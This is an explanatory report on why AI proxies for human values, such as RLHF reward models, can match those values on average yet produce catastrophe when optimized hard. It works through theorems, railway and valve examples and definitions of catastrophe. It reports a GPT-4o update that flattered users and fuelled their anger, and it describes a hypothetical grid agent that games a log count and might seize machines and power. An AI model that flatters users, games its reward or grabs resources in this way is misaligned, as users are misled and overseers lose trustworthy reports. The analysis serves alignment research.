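# Proxies that match human values on average: why optimizing them can still end in catastrophe

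## Human values, proxies and what it means for them to agree

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Hardly anyone can write that down in full, so developers give a system a proxy for it, such as a score or a model of human approval. A good proxy gives the right answer in almost every situation. But a capable system steers towards the situations its proxy rates highest rather than encountering situations at random, and some of those may be rated highly by mistake. Researchers used to judge by intuition how reassuring it is that a proxy is right in almost every situation, but they have recently begun to prove theorems about it.

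Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, illustrate the problem with a railway junction. Two trains approach two switches, which an AI system sets. Each train can go straight or turn, so there are four possible outcomes. Each outcome is a *state*, meaning one complete way the world could be. The people who run the railway want both trains to go straight. They dislike unnecessary turns, especially by train 1, and the trains crash if both turn. The *human value function*, f, expresses these preferences as numbers from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. It gives 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 to only train 2 turning, 0.4 to only train 1 turning and 0 to the crash.

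The AI system acts on its own value function, g, which it learned in training and which ought to resemble f. This function is the *proxy*. Since the developers cannot make sure that g equals f, they test whether the two are similar enough and deploy the system if g passes. This test is the *proxy condition*. Suppose it allows g to be wrong on one state in four. Then a g that matches f on the three safe outcomes but gives the crash a 1.0 will pass. Nobody would approve that g with only four states to check, but twenty switches already produce more than a million.

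### Why developers end up with proxies

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) calls reliance on proxies largely unavoidable, because a developer can rarely specify a reward that captures the intended behaviour exactly. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People read several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The chatbot therefore learns from a network's extrapolation of some people's choices to all the answers that nobody compared, rather than directly from human values.

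The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, is used to turn comparisons into scores. If two answers w and l have the scores r(w) and r(l), the formula puts the probability that a person prefers w at e^r(w) / (e^r(w) + e^r(l)). Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on the method, describes several weaknesses in the data. People's preferences drift while they are labelling and depend on how a question is put. Sometimes they run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no single score can reproduce. One number also has to stand for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Collecting such data well is hard enough, according to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that many new teams instead use feedback from another AI system or a ready-made reward model, which makes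 their proxy an imitation of someone else's.

Rewards that look objective have gaps too. Shang and colleagues point out that automatic marking of mathematics usually ignores the intermediate steps and sometimes misreads the answer, and that unit tests for code are inherently incomplete. Similar problems arise outside language models. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to include arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and other factors. Many of these are hard to measure, and the designer would also have to decide how much weight to give each one.

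OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up presumably goes with a good answer most of the time, but it also goes with flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the updated model tried to please users, even by validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days after release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's more technical explanation, that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

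### From Goodhart's law to the fragility of value

This worry predates AI. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. For example, weddings may correlate with both births and ring sales, but a government that restricted ring sales would not lower the birth rate, because people would marry without rings. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives Goodhart's original wording and notes that later writers have interpreted it more broadly.

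Goodhart's law is now best known in a broader form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives everyday examples, such as step counts for health, test scores for education and citations for good research. A university department that maximizes its number of publications may at first do better research. Later its members may publish many variations of one paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Neth also acknowledges that proxies let people make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure.

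Goodhart's law describes a tendency but doesn't specify how bad the outcome gets. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, went much further, arguing that a future whose guiding goals do not inherit human morals reliably and in detail will contain "almost nothing of worth". In one of his examples, a mind has almost all human values and lacks only people's dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It would find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thought there was more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, though he did not think this of every value.

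In the essay, Yudkowsky states that most altered values lead to a dull future but gives little argument for it, saying that about three quarters of his earlier posts make the supporting case. Readers objected at once. In the comment thread that opens with the question *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader complained that the claim was not properly defined without a way to list the possible value functions and sample from them. Another accepted that relentless pursuit of a slightly wrong goal would probably end in a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single agent gained an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) later granted that only a narrow range of futures may capture most of the achievable value, but argued that people may still hit a small target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce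 something that flies, yet flying machines are common because engineers set out to build them.

The complaint about definitions seems the most useful of these. Leaving out boredom is a small change to a written description of human values, but whether it is a small change to the value function depends on how many states it affects, how much it affects them, and who is measuring.

### Five measures of agreement

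The *error* in a state x is the gap between the two functions in that state, |g(x) − f(x)|. A proxy condition can limit any of several quantities.

- The share of states that differ. Cross and colleagues use this for a finite world: draw a state at random, each one equally likely, and require Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ β.
- The share that differ by more than a tolerance α. For a continuous world, where tiny discrepancies are everywhere, they require Pr[|g(x) − f(x)| > α] < β.
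- The mean error, E|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε.
- The correlation. Subtract from each function its own average, divide by its own standard deviation, multiply the two results in each state and average the products. Laidlaw and colleagues count a function as a proxy when this figure, r, is above zero for ordinary behaviour.
- The largest error. *Uniform agreement* means |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε in every single state.

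Limits on the mean error, or on the share of states with a large error, are forms of *average agreement*. Correlation is also an average. The junction example shows how differently the same function can score on these measures. Of the three proxies below, the one that ranks the crash highest comes from Cross and colleagues, and the other two are invented for comparison.

| | Human value | Crash on top | Slightly off | Halved |
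|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Crash | 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| *Share of states that differ* | | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| *Share off by more than 0.1* | | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| *Mean error* | | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| *Correlation* | | −0.13 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| *Largest error* | | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

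Ranking the proxies by the share of states where they differ from human values puts the crash proxy first and the slightly-off proxy last, but passengers on the trains would rank those two the other way round. With a tolerance of 0.1, the slightly-off proxy counts as agreeing with human values. The crash proxy and the halved proxy have the same mean error, although the halved proxy ranks all four states in the same order as people do.

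Reward models are usually judged by a different measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected ones. Shang and colleagues say a main reason for its popularity is that it requires only people's choices, not the true values. Of the junction's six pairs of states, the crash proxy ranks three correctly and the other two proxies rank all six correctly.

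A limit on the mean error implies a limit on the share of states with large errors, and vice versa. If the mean error is ε, then at most a share ε/α of the states can be off by more than α, since otherwise those states alone would push the mean above ε. For example, a mean error of 0.001 leaves at most 1% of states off by more than 0.1. Conversely, if a share β of states is off by more than α, the mean error is at most α + β, because no error on a scale from 0 to 1 exceeds 1.

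### A common scale

The halved proxy looks bad in the table because of its scale, which doesn't affect the preferences it represents. In decision theory, a utility function is normally fixed only up to what Neth calls a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying it by any positive number or adding any constant leaves its preferences unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, so subtracting one person's Celsius reading from another's Fahrenheit reading doesn't give the difference in temperature.

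*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that directly measuring the distance between two reward functions can badly misjudge whether they agree. Multiplying a reward function by a huge positive constant moves it far from the original but leaves its ranking of every course of action unchanged. A reward function scaled down towards zero comes arbitrarily close to its own negative, even though the two give opposite rankings. Reward models inherit part of this ambiguity from the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts choices using only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a score of zero has no particular meaning.

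There are several ways to put human values and a proxy on a common scale, and they do not agree with one another. For finite worlds, Cross and colleagues assume a calibrated scale on which 0 is the worst outcome imaginable and 1 the best, for both the humans and the AI system, though no actual state need reach either end. This assumption about what the numbers mean makes subtraction legitimate, but no measurement establishes it. For continuous worlds, they rescale each function so that its own worst state gets 0 and its own best gets 1.

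Stretching turns the halved proxy into an exact copy of the stretched human value function, as it should, but it also makes the crash proxy wrong in all four states instead of one. The crash proxy's lowest value, 0.4 for train 1 turning alone, becomes 0. Its four values become 0.83, 0.5, 0 and 1, compared with 1, 0.78, 0.44 and 0 for the humans, and its mean error rises from 0.25 to 0.47. So "differs in a quarter of states" has no meaning until someone chooses the scale.

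Correlation avoids the choice by subtracting averages and dividing by spreads. The distance measure EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) does the same for reward functions. It first removes differences due to reward shaping, which never affect which behaviour is best, and then correlates what remains. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains that this makes the result unaffected by shift and scale. But the averages and spreads depend on which states are included and how often each is counted.

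### The sampling distribution

Every figure in the table except the largest error assumes that the four states are equally likely, which is rarely true in real tests. Suppose the developers test their proxies on the records of human signallers, who sent both trains straight 90% of the time, turned only train 2 in 6% of cases and only train 1 in 3.9%, and caused a crash in 0.1%. Under these weights, the crash proxy's mean error falls from 0.25 to 0.001, and its correlation with human value rises from −0.13 to 0.96. The harmless halved proxy now has a mean error of 0.43. These changes come entirely from the *sampling distribution*, the probabilities with which the test draws its states. If the records contained no crashes, the crash proxy would get a perfect score.

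Laidlaw and colleagues think designers arrive at proxies by imagining a typical range of behaviour and picking a reward that fits it. In a traffic simulation where a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow, a designer might reward average speed, because with ordinary human drivers higher speeds go with shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* therefore measures correlation under a "base policy", a reference way of behaving, and lets the proxy and the true reward differ by any amount in states that policy rarely or never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues see this as an advantage. They considered a stricter definition, with a fixed limit on the error in every state, and found that in many realistic cases proxies exceed any such limit. Their definition describes actual proxies convincingly, but as a safety guarantee it leaves out unfamiliar states, which are the ones a test would most need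 to cover.

Skalse and colleagues make the same criticism of test sets. A good test score shows only that a learned reward function is accurate on one distribution of data, and optimizing the function moves the system off that distribution.

The choice of distribution matters more for some measures than for others. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) compared reward functions for a simulated maze on data from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of both. EPIC distances were similar in all three cases, while two rival measures varied widely, one of them especially. But sampling more broadly can introduce errors. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* observes that EPIC's first step evaluates learned reward functions on transitions unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

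Treating all states as equally likely is also not a neutral choice, because the probabilities depend on how the states are counted. The junction has four states if we count by switch settings, and one of them is a crash. If we instead count each of the hundred places along the track where the trains might collide as a separate state, 100 of the 103 states are crashes. For a chatbot, giving equal weight to every possible string of characters would make the test almost entirely gibberish.

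### An average over all states, or a promise about each

Cross and colleagues warn that disastrous proxies can satisfy even strong "alignment guarantees applying to the entire state space". That phrase could mean that the guarantee concerns an average over all states, or that it holds for each state separately. A country's average income covers every citizen in the first sense, because everyone's income goes into it, but it doesn't show whether a given person can pay the rent. The limits that Cross and colleagues place on shares of states are guarantees of this averaging kind.

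Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, or about a million. Suppose a proxy for this larger railway has a mean error of 0.001 when every state is equally likely. The errors then add up to about 1,000. Since the error in any one state is at most 1, the proxy could be exactly right in 999,000 states and wrong by the full length of the scale in the other thousand, which could all be crashes that it rates 1. A proxy that is off by 0.001 in every state has the same mean error but would do almost no harm, so a developer cannot tell from the average alone which kind of proxy they have.

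Reducing the mean error does help, but the more states there are, the smaller it must be to rule out a large error in any of them. With a million states, the mean error must be below one in a million to rule out even one full-scale error, and no more than one in ten million to guarantee that every state is within 0.1 of its true value. Each additional switch doubles the number of states and halves the mean error that developers can allow. In a continuous world, no positive limit is small enough to rule out a large error, as Cross and colleagues prove for tests that limit the share of states with a large error.

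If the proxy is within ε of human value in every state, then even unlimited optimization of the proxy loses at most 2ε of human value. Average agreement gives no such limit, because the optimizer may pick the one state that the proxy badly overrates. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) splits the loss from optimizing a proxy into two parts. One part depends on underestimates, and it stays small as long as at least one good option is rated fairly. The other is the largest overestimate anywhere, and it stays small only if the proxy overrates no option by much. On the million-state railway, a proxy could rate a thousand good settings at zero and the trains would still run well on one of the others. But if the proxy gave its top rating to a setting that causes a crash, optimizing it would lead to that crash.

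## What counts as optimization and what counts as catastrophe

A crash setting at the top of the proxy's ranking does harm only if the AI system searches thoroughly enough to find it. To prove theorems about this, researchers have to define what it means to search harder and how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. They have used "catastrophe" for very different things, from the worst possible state of the world to a waste of effort.

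### Four properties of an optimizer

Cross and colleagues define optimization by its effect on probabilities and leave open how the system works inside. Before the AI system acts, every state has some chance of coming about, and these chances form a starting distribution, p. The system then shifts probability towards states that its value function g rates highly. How far it shifts them depends on its *optimizing power*, k, which can be any number from zero upwards. The result is a new distribution, Ω_k(g, p). If E_k and Pr_k stand for averages and probabilities under this new distribution, and sup g for the highest value that g reaches or approaches, then Ω is an *optimizer* when it has four properties:

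1. Without power, nothing changes: Ω_0(g, p) = p.
2. More power never lowers the expected value of the target: if j < k, then E_j[g(x)] ≤ E_k[g(x)].
3. As k grows without limit, the system almost certainly ends up in a state with a rating close to the maximum: Pr_k[g(x) > M] → 1 for every M < sup g.
4. As k grows without limit, the expected value of the target approaches the maximum: E_k[g(x)] → sup g.

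The last two properties are equivalent if the ratings have a minimum and a maximum. For example, if the maximum is 1 and the expected rating has reached 0.999, then at most 1% of the probability can lie on states rated 0.9 or lower. Without a maximum, a system can have one property without the other. Suppose a system takes a gamble with a 1 in k chance of a state worth k² and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected value is k, which grows without limit as k increases, yet it nearly always ends up with nothing. Property 3 excludes such systems. Cross and colleagues cite one philosophical paper on each side of the dispute over whether a rational agent should accept gambles of this kind. Property 4 excludes systems that nearly always do well but run a tiny risk of ever worse disasters. All their results concern bounded value functions, so they don't depend on how the dispute is resolved.

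The definition is broad enough to include a system that jumps to a single top-rated state as soon as k exceeds zero. The same value of k can therefore mean weak optimization in one system and a complete search in another.

### The Boltzmann optimizer

To calculate anything at intermediate power, one has to pick a particular optimizer. Cross and colleagues use the *Boltzmann optimizer*, which in a finite world makes the probability of each state proportional to p(x)·e^(k·g(x)):

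Ω_k(g, p)(x) = p(x)·e^(k·g(x)) / Σ_y p(y)·e^(k·g(y))

The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If g rates one state d higher than another, optimization multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^(k·d). Suppose all four states of the railway junction are equally likely at the start, and the proxy gives the crash a 1.0. The chance of a crash then rises from 25% at k = 0 to 31% at k = 1 and 70% at k = 10, while expected human value falls from 0.50 to 0.49 and 0.26. The proxy that halved every human value does not cause this damage, because halving g has the same effect as halving k. Optimizing that proxy with twice the power gives the same probabilities as optimizing human values.

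The formula is also closer to AI training than it looks. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a system that chooses among policies, or ways of behaving. The system maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the *KL divergence* from a starting distribution over policies. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each option has become. The solution is the Boltzmann formula with policies in place of states and λ, which the paper calls optimization pressure, in place of k.

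*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes RLHF in nearly the same way. Developers train a language model to maximize expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model, so 1/β corresponds to k, and a weak penalty means strong optimization. This correspondence holds for the exact solution, which real training only approximates. The paper also considers a cruder kind of optimization, in which the system discards every option scoring below a threshold and picks at random from the rest.

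### One bad state in a million

This example is invented, and its figures were calculated for this report with the Boltzmann formula, not taken from any of these papers. A world has a million equally likely states, with human values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The proxy equals the human value in every state except one worthless state, where the proxy is 1. Its mean error is one in a million.

| Optimizing power (k) | Chance of the worthless state | Expected proxy value | Expected human value |
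|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 70 | 6.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 94 | 51% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The worthless state's rating is only 0.1 higher than that of the best other state. At k = 50, this makes it about 148 times as likely as that state. But all the other states combined are about 22,000 times as likely as the best one among them, so the system rarely ends up in the worthless state. Near k = 94, both ratios are about 12,000, so the worthless state is about as likely as all the others combined. As k increases further, the first ratio keeps growing exponentially while the second slowly shrinks.

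Someone testing this system at moderate power would see nothing wrong. At k = 20, expected human value is 0.85, almost the same as if the system optimized human values directly. In a thousand test runs, there is about a one-in-eight chance of hitting the worthless state at least once. Expected human value keeps rising until about k = 46, so a developer extrapolating from results up to that point would conclude that more power is better. Monitoring the proxy's score would not reveal the problem either, because the score keeps rising throughout the collapse.

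The change is even more abrupt with the threshold method. A threshold of 0.8999 leaves 111 good states and the worthless one, and a random pick among them is worth 0.89 on average. A threshold slightly above 0.9 leaves only the worthless state.

In their discussion, Cross and colleagues say they fear that a runaway could occur "without warning", even if people stay alert for signs of misalignment, but they don't prove it. The million-state example shows one way this could happen, but it depends on the error being rare. On the four-state junction, human value fell from the start. If the proxy in the million-state world gave a rating of 1 to a thousand worthless states instead of one, human value would peak at about 0.79 near k = 13, and by k = 20 about one run in nine would end badly, which testers would surely notice. Making the proxy more accurate removes those early failures but not the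 final one. With one bad state in a billion, the worthless state would overtake all the others at about k = 158 instead of 94.

### Catastrophic under every optimizer

Cross and colleagues judge a proxy by what happens as k goes to infinity, which they summarize informally as *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic*. They have in mind a situation where developers align a system once, with a technique such as RLHF, and then deploy it without realigning it. If the system later becomes more powerful, perhaps by improving itself, the original test is the only protection, so a result that holds only up to k = 50 would give little assurance.

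Let η be some level of human value that is at least as high as the worst state's and lower than the best state's (inf f ≤ η < sup f). A proxy g is *η-catastrophic* for f if, for every starting distribution p and every optimizer Ω,

lim sup_{k→∞} E_k[f(x)] ≤ η.

The definition uses a "lim sup" because expected human value might keep fluctuating as power grows. The value may rise above η for a while, but any excess must shrink to zero in the long run. If η is the value of the worst state, the proxy is called simply *catastrophic*, and expected human value converges to that minimum.

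A lower η means a worse outcome, and a proxy that is 0.2-catastrophic is automatically 0.5-catastrophic as well. The regret, meaning the human value lost by optimizing the proxy instead of f, comes to at least sup f − η in the limit. (Cross and colleagues call this difference the maximum regret, but η is a ceiling on human value, which makes the difference a floor on the loss.)

In a finite world, a proxy is η-catastrophic exactly when every state it rates highest has a human value of η or less. To prove that every η-catastrophic proxy meets this condition, Cross and colleagues choose any top-rated state and consider an optimizer that jumps straight to it. The definition covers every optimizer, including this one, so the state's human value must be η or less. The converse follows from property 3, because any optimizer ends up with nearly all its probability on top-rated states.

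### What the definition leaves out

The definition is hard to satisfy because it requires harm under every optimizer and every starting distribution. Suppose the junction proxy gives 1.0 to the crash and also to both trains going straight. An optimizer could then always choose the crash or always choose the safe setting. The Boltzmann optimizer keeps the two in their starting proportions, so half its runs end in a crash if all four states were equally likely at first. If the starting distribution instead follows the human signallers' records, with 900 safe straight runs for every crash, about one run in 900 ends in a crash. Most railway managers would probably consider this proxy too dangerous to install, but it isn't catastrophic, or even η-catastrophic for any permitted η, because one possible optimizer reaches the best state.

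This strict definition makes for a stronger theorem that catastrophic proxies exist, because the conclusion holds whatever the search method or starting point. But a proxy that doesn't meet the definition isn't necessarily safe.

The definition also leaves out everything that happens before the limit. In the million-state world, suppose the proxy rates the best state 1 and ten thousand worthless states 0.99. With unlimited power, the Boltzmann optimizer finds the best state, so the definition doesn't count the proxy as catastrophic. But between k = 100 and k = 400, more than 99% of runs end in a worthless state, and the best state doesn't become more likely than those ten thousand combined until about k = 920. Real systems have finite power, and one with this proxy might never reach that level.

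"Catastrophic" in its full sense refers to the worst state in the modelled world, however mild that state is. If engineers made collisions at the junction impossible, three states would remain, and the worst would be an unnecessary turn by train 1, with a value of 0.4. A proxy that rated this turn highest would count as catastrophic, although the only result is a delay. Specifying an η avoids this problem, because 0.4 on a calibrated scale means the same thing in both worlds. For continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues stretch f so that its worst state always gets 0, so the value doesn't measure how bad that state is in absolute terms.

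### Worse than doing nothing useful

Marklund and colleagues set the threshold by comparing the system with two kinds of ignorance. The first is an *uninformed policy*, which contains no information about the environment or what people want. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialized neural network falls over and lies there. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best that any uninformed policy can achieve on average. They describe it as "useless but benign" and regard it as the designer's position before any AI has been deployed.

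The second is an *uninformed reward function*, which is unrelated to the environment or to human wishes. Now the robot is superintelligent and knows exactly how the world works, but it pursues a goal encoded by a random network. It would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and Marklund and colleagues expect the result to be terrible for people. The best average outcome from optimizing an uninformed reward function is the *primordial value*, V̄.

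They then allow any safety threshold V† between the two, with a small margin above the lower one:

V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when a system optimizes the best uninformed reward function. Performance below V† counts as catastrophic, even if it is not the worst possible. On their scale, true reward runs from −1 to 1 and most outcomes are worth close to 0, so the primordial value is also near 0. A system that pursued the opposite of what people want could do much worse, but they are concerned with systems that are indifferent to people.

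Comparing an AI system with having no useful AI system at all is appealing because people actually have that choice, but the comparison works only if ignorant behaviour is safer than the skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal. That condition fails in the million-state world, where a random policy and a perfect optimizer with a random goal both end up in what is effectively a random state, worth 0.45 on average, so no threshold can separate them. Marklund and colleagues assume a world more like the robot's, where random movements accomplish almost nothing and serious harm takes competence. This seems right for a robot in a room, but it is less obvious for a system that already controls something dangerous, where a random command may do plenty of damage.

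### No better than the starting model

Kwa and colleagues use a much weaker standard. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They define *catastrophic Goodhart* as the case where U can become arbitrarily high while V is no higher than it was for the model before optimization. Whether this happens depends mainly on how often extremely large errors occur.

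A chatbot could reach this condition without changing much. Suppose it answers as before 99.9% of the time, and in the remaining 0.1% produces a meaningless string that the reward model scores at a million. Its average proxy reward rises by about 1,000, while the average quality of its answers barely changes. Raising the string's score raises the average further, without limit. Cross and colleagues would not call this optimization, because property 3 requires nearly all the probability to end up on highly rated outcomes. The threshold method, which Kwa and colleagues also analyse, meets that requirement.

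The work began as a series of forum posts, where a commenter objected to the word "catastrophic". The commenter wrote that ending up no better off than without optimization "isn't very bad", because that is where people started. An AI company might even take the result as good news, the commenter argued, since at worst the system would do no harm. The researchers replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing an old skill while it learns a new one. They added that a random outcome may be harmful if a very capable system brings it about.

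They also had a mathematical reason for stopping at "no better". Their main model assumes that the error is independent of the true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of the original posts, points out that under this assumption, selecting options that score above a threshold on the proxy never makes the expected result worse than random, because more valuable options are more likely to pass. Without independence, the post adds, the result can be worse than random even if the evaluator is right on average about options of every quality. For example, suppose half of all plans are worth +1 and are scored accurately, while the other half are worth −1 and are equally likely to be scored 10 too high or 10 too low. The errors average to zero within each group, but every plan that scores above 5 is worth −1.

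The objection is fair as a point about language. A company that spends a fortune on training and gets a chatbot no better than the one it started with has a failed product, which is very different from what Cross and colleagues mean by "catastrophe."

### A useless but harmless outcome

One case separates the three definitions. Marklund and colleagues discuss a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Suppose its proxy counts "grid healthy" entries in a log. The agent learns to do nothing but write more and more of these entries on a spare computer, while human operators run the grid as they always have. Suppose also that a permanent blackout is worth 0 to people, the present grid 0.5 and the best possible grid 0.9.

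If more power only ever leads to more log entries, this proxy is 0.5-catastrophic but not catastrophic under Cross and colleagues' definition, since people lose the improvements they hoped for but keep what they had. It is not catastrophic under Marklund and colleagues' definition, because the threshold for catastrophe can't be higher than the contemporary value. In their grid example, that is the value of running the grid under current human practices, which people still have. The proxy is catastrophic under Kwa and colleagues' definition, because its score grows without limit while the grid runs no better than before. That result depends on the scoring scale. If the developers rescaled the count to lie between 0 and 1, the agent could write the same entries, but its score could no longer grow without limit and the definition would not apply.

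Such an outcome probably would not stay harmless, though, as the agent became more powerful. A spare computer can hold only a limited number of log entries, so an agent able to acquire more machines could raise its score by doing so. At some point those machines would need electricity that people were using.

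## Why a proxy can be right almost everywhere and still be catastrophic

In a finite world, unlimited optimization of a proxy is catastrophic exactly when all the states the proxy rates highest are the worst ones for people. How accurately it rates the other states makes no difference. A test that counts errors across the whole world therefore protects people only if it is strict enough to rule out proxies whose top-rated states are all bad. Cross and colleagues calculate how strict the test must be.

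### One wrong state

The proxy condition lets g differ from f in at most a share β of the |X| states of the world. Suppose people do not value all states equally and rate none of them a perfect 1. Then, by Theorem 4.1, a catastrophic proxy can meet the condition if and only if β ≥ 1/|X|, which means the condition allows at least one wrong state.

The proof has two cases. If β is below 1/|X|, even one wrong state is too many, so only f passes, and optimizing f leads to the states people like best. If β is at least 1/|X|, let y be one of the worst states, and let g equal f everywhere except at y, where g(y) = 1. This g passes because it has only one error. Every other state has a rating below 1, so y has the highest rating, and any optimizer eventually puts nearly all its probability there. Expected human value falls to f(y), the lowest value in that world.

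The railway junction has four states, so its threshold is 1/4. A test with β below 1/4 would reject the proxy that ranks the crash highest, but it would also reject every other proxy except an exact copy of f.

With 30 switches there are 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) settings, and the threshold drops to about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A test that tolerated errors in one setting per million would be remarkably strict for machine learning, yet it would allow 1,073 wrong settings, and one is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. Checking every setting at one per second would take 34 years. Random checks would take longer because some would repeat earlier ones. A 95% chance of finding a single bad setting would require about 3.2 billion random checks, which would take about a century at the same speed. Cross and colleagues call the necessary strictness "untenable" for large numbers of switches, which seems fair.

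### When some states are perfect

The result changes if people give some states the full 1. Theorem 4.2 covers this case for value functions with at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy can then pass if and only if

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / |X|.

If a proxy rates even one perfect state correctly, that state gets a 1, the highest possible rating, so an optimizer could choose it and give people exactly what they want. A catastrophic proxy must therefore be wrong about every perfect state. If those were its only errors, it would still rate the remaining states correctly, and either a mediocre state or one of the marked-down perfect states would come out ahead of the worst one. Putting a worst state on top takes at least one more error. That many errors is also enough, because a proxy that rates every perfect state 0 and one of the worst states 1 is catastrophic.

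The table shows both theorems at the junction. In the last three columns, people consider it perfect when both trains go straight.

| | Human value | Proxy with one error | Human value, one perfect state | Proxy with one error | Proxy with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
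| Crash | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *Share of states that differ* | | 25% | | 25% | 50% |
| *Catastrophic?* | | yes | | no | yes |

Cross and colleagues describe this theorem as slightly more optimistic, because a looser test is enough for people who are happy with many outcomes. In theory, the gain can be very large. If half the settings of the 30-switch railway were perfect, a proxy would have to be wrong in more than half of all settings to be catastrophic.

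Most of this comfort comes from how the definition handles ties. In the fifth column, one error ties the crash with the perfect setting. The definition doesn't count this tie as catastrophic because an optimizer could always choose the straight tracks, but the proxy gives it no reason to prefer them.

More errors make the problem worse well before the threshold. Suppose that 1% of the settings on the large railway are perfect, that at least as many cause the worst possible crash, and that the test allows as many errors as there are perfect settings. The test is then just strict enough to exclude every catastrophic proxy. But a proxy can still pass if it gives a score of 1 to about 10.7 million crash settings, as many as there are perfect ones. With unlimited optimization power and every setting equally likely at the start, the Boltzmann optimizer would crash the trains half the time.

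The theorem also depends on the maximum rating of 1 in two ways that have little to do with safety. First, if people found a tiny flaw in the perfect settings and rated them 0.999, Theorem 4.1 would apply instead. The threshold would fall from half of all settings to a single one, although people's preferences had hardly changed. Second, the tie arises only because no rating can exceed 1, but reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula have no fixed top score. If the proxy could rate the crash 2, one error would be enough again, however many perfect states there were.

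### A thin spike

A strict enough β excludes catastrophic proxies in a finite world, but no β does in a continuous one. Cross and colleagues describe a continuous world by n numbers between 0 and 1, which could be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. They require f and g to be continuous, so neither can jump, and each to reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. The test passes g if the probability of an error larger than α is below β. They prove that for every f, and for all α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes (Theorem 5.1).

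The proof constructs such a proxy, and an invented world with a single coordinate is enough to show how. A valve supplies a town with water and can be set anywhere from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). People value each setting at exactly that number. The test checks settings uniformly at random, with a tolerance α of 0.1 and a limit β of 1%.

1. *Clamp the human value function.* Choose a small number λ, equal to α/2 or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Raise every value below λ to λ and lower every value above 1 − λ to 1 − λ. Here λ is 0.05, so the clamped ratings run from 0.05 to 0.95. None of them is off by more than 0.05, and the test ignores errors that small.
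2. *Add a spike at the worst state.* Give the closed valve a rating of 1, and let the rating fall in a straight line to the clamped level at a distance δ.
3. *Add a dip somewhere else.* At some other position, such as half open, let the rating drop to 0 and climb back over the same distance δ. The dip is there for the sake of the common scale, because the clamped function no longer reaches 0 and every value function has to.
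4. *Shrink the spike and the dip.* Only inside them can the error exceed α. The spike covers a share δ of the valve's positions and the dip covers 2δ. With δ = 0.003, that comes to 0.9%, and the proxy passes.

In more dimensions, the spike and the dip become cones over small balls, but the steps are the same. We can make the spike thin enough for any α and β.

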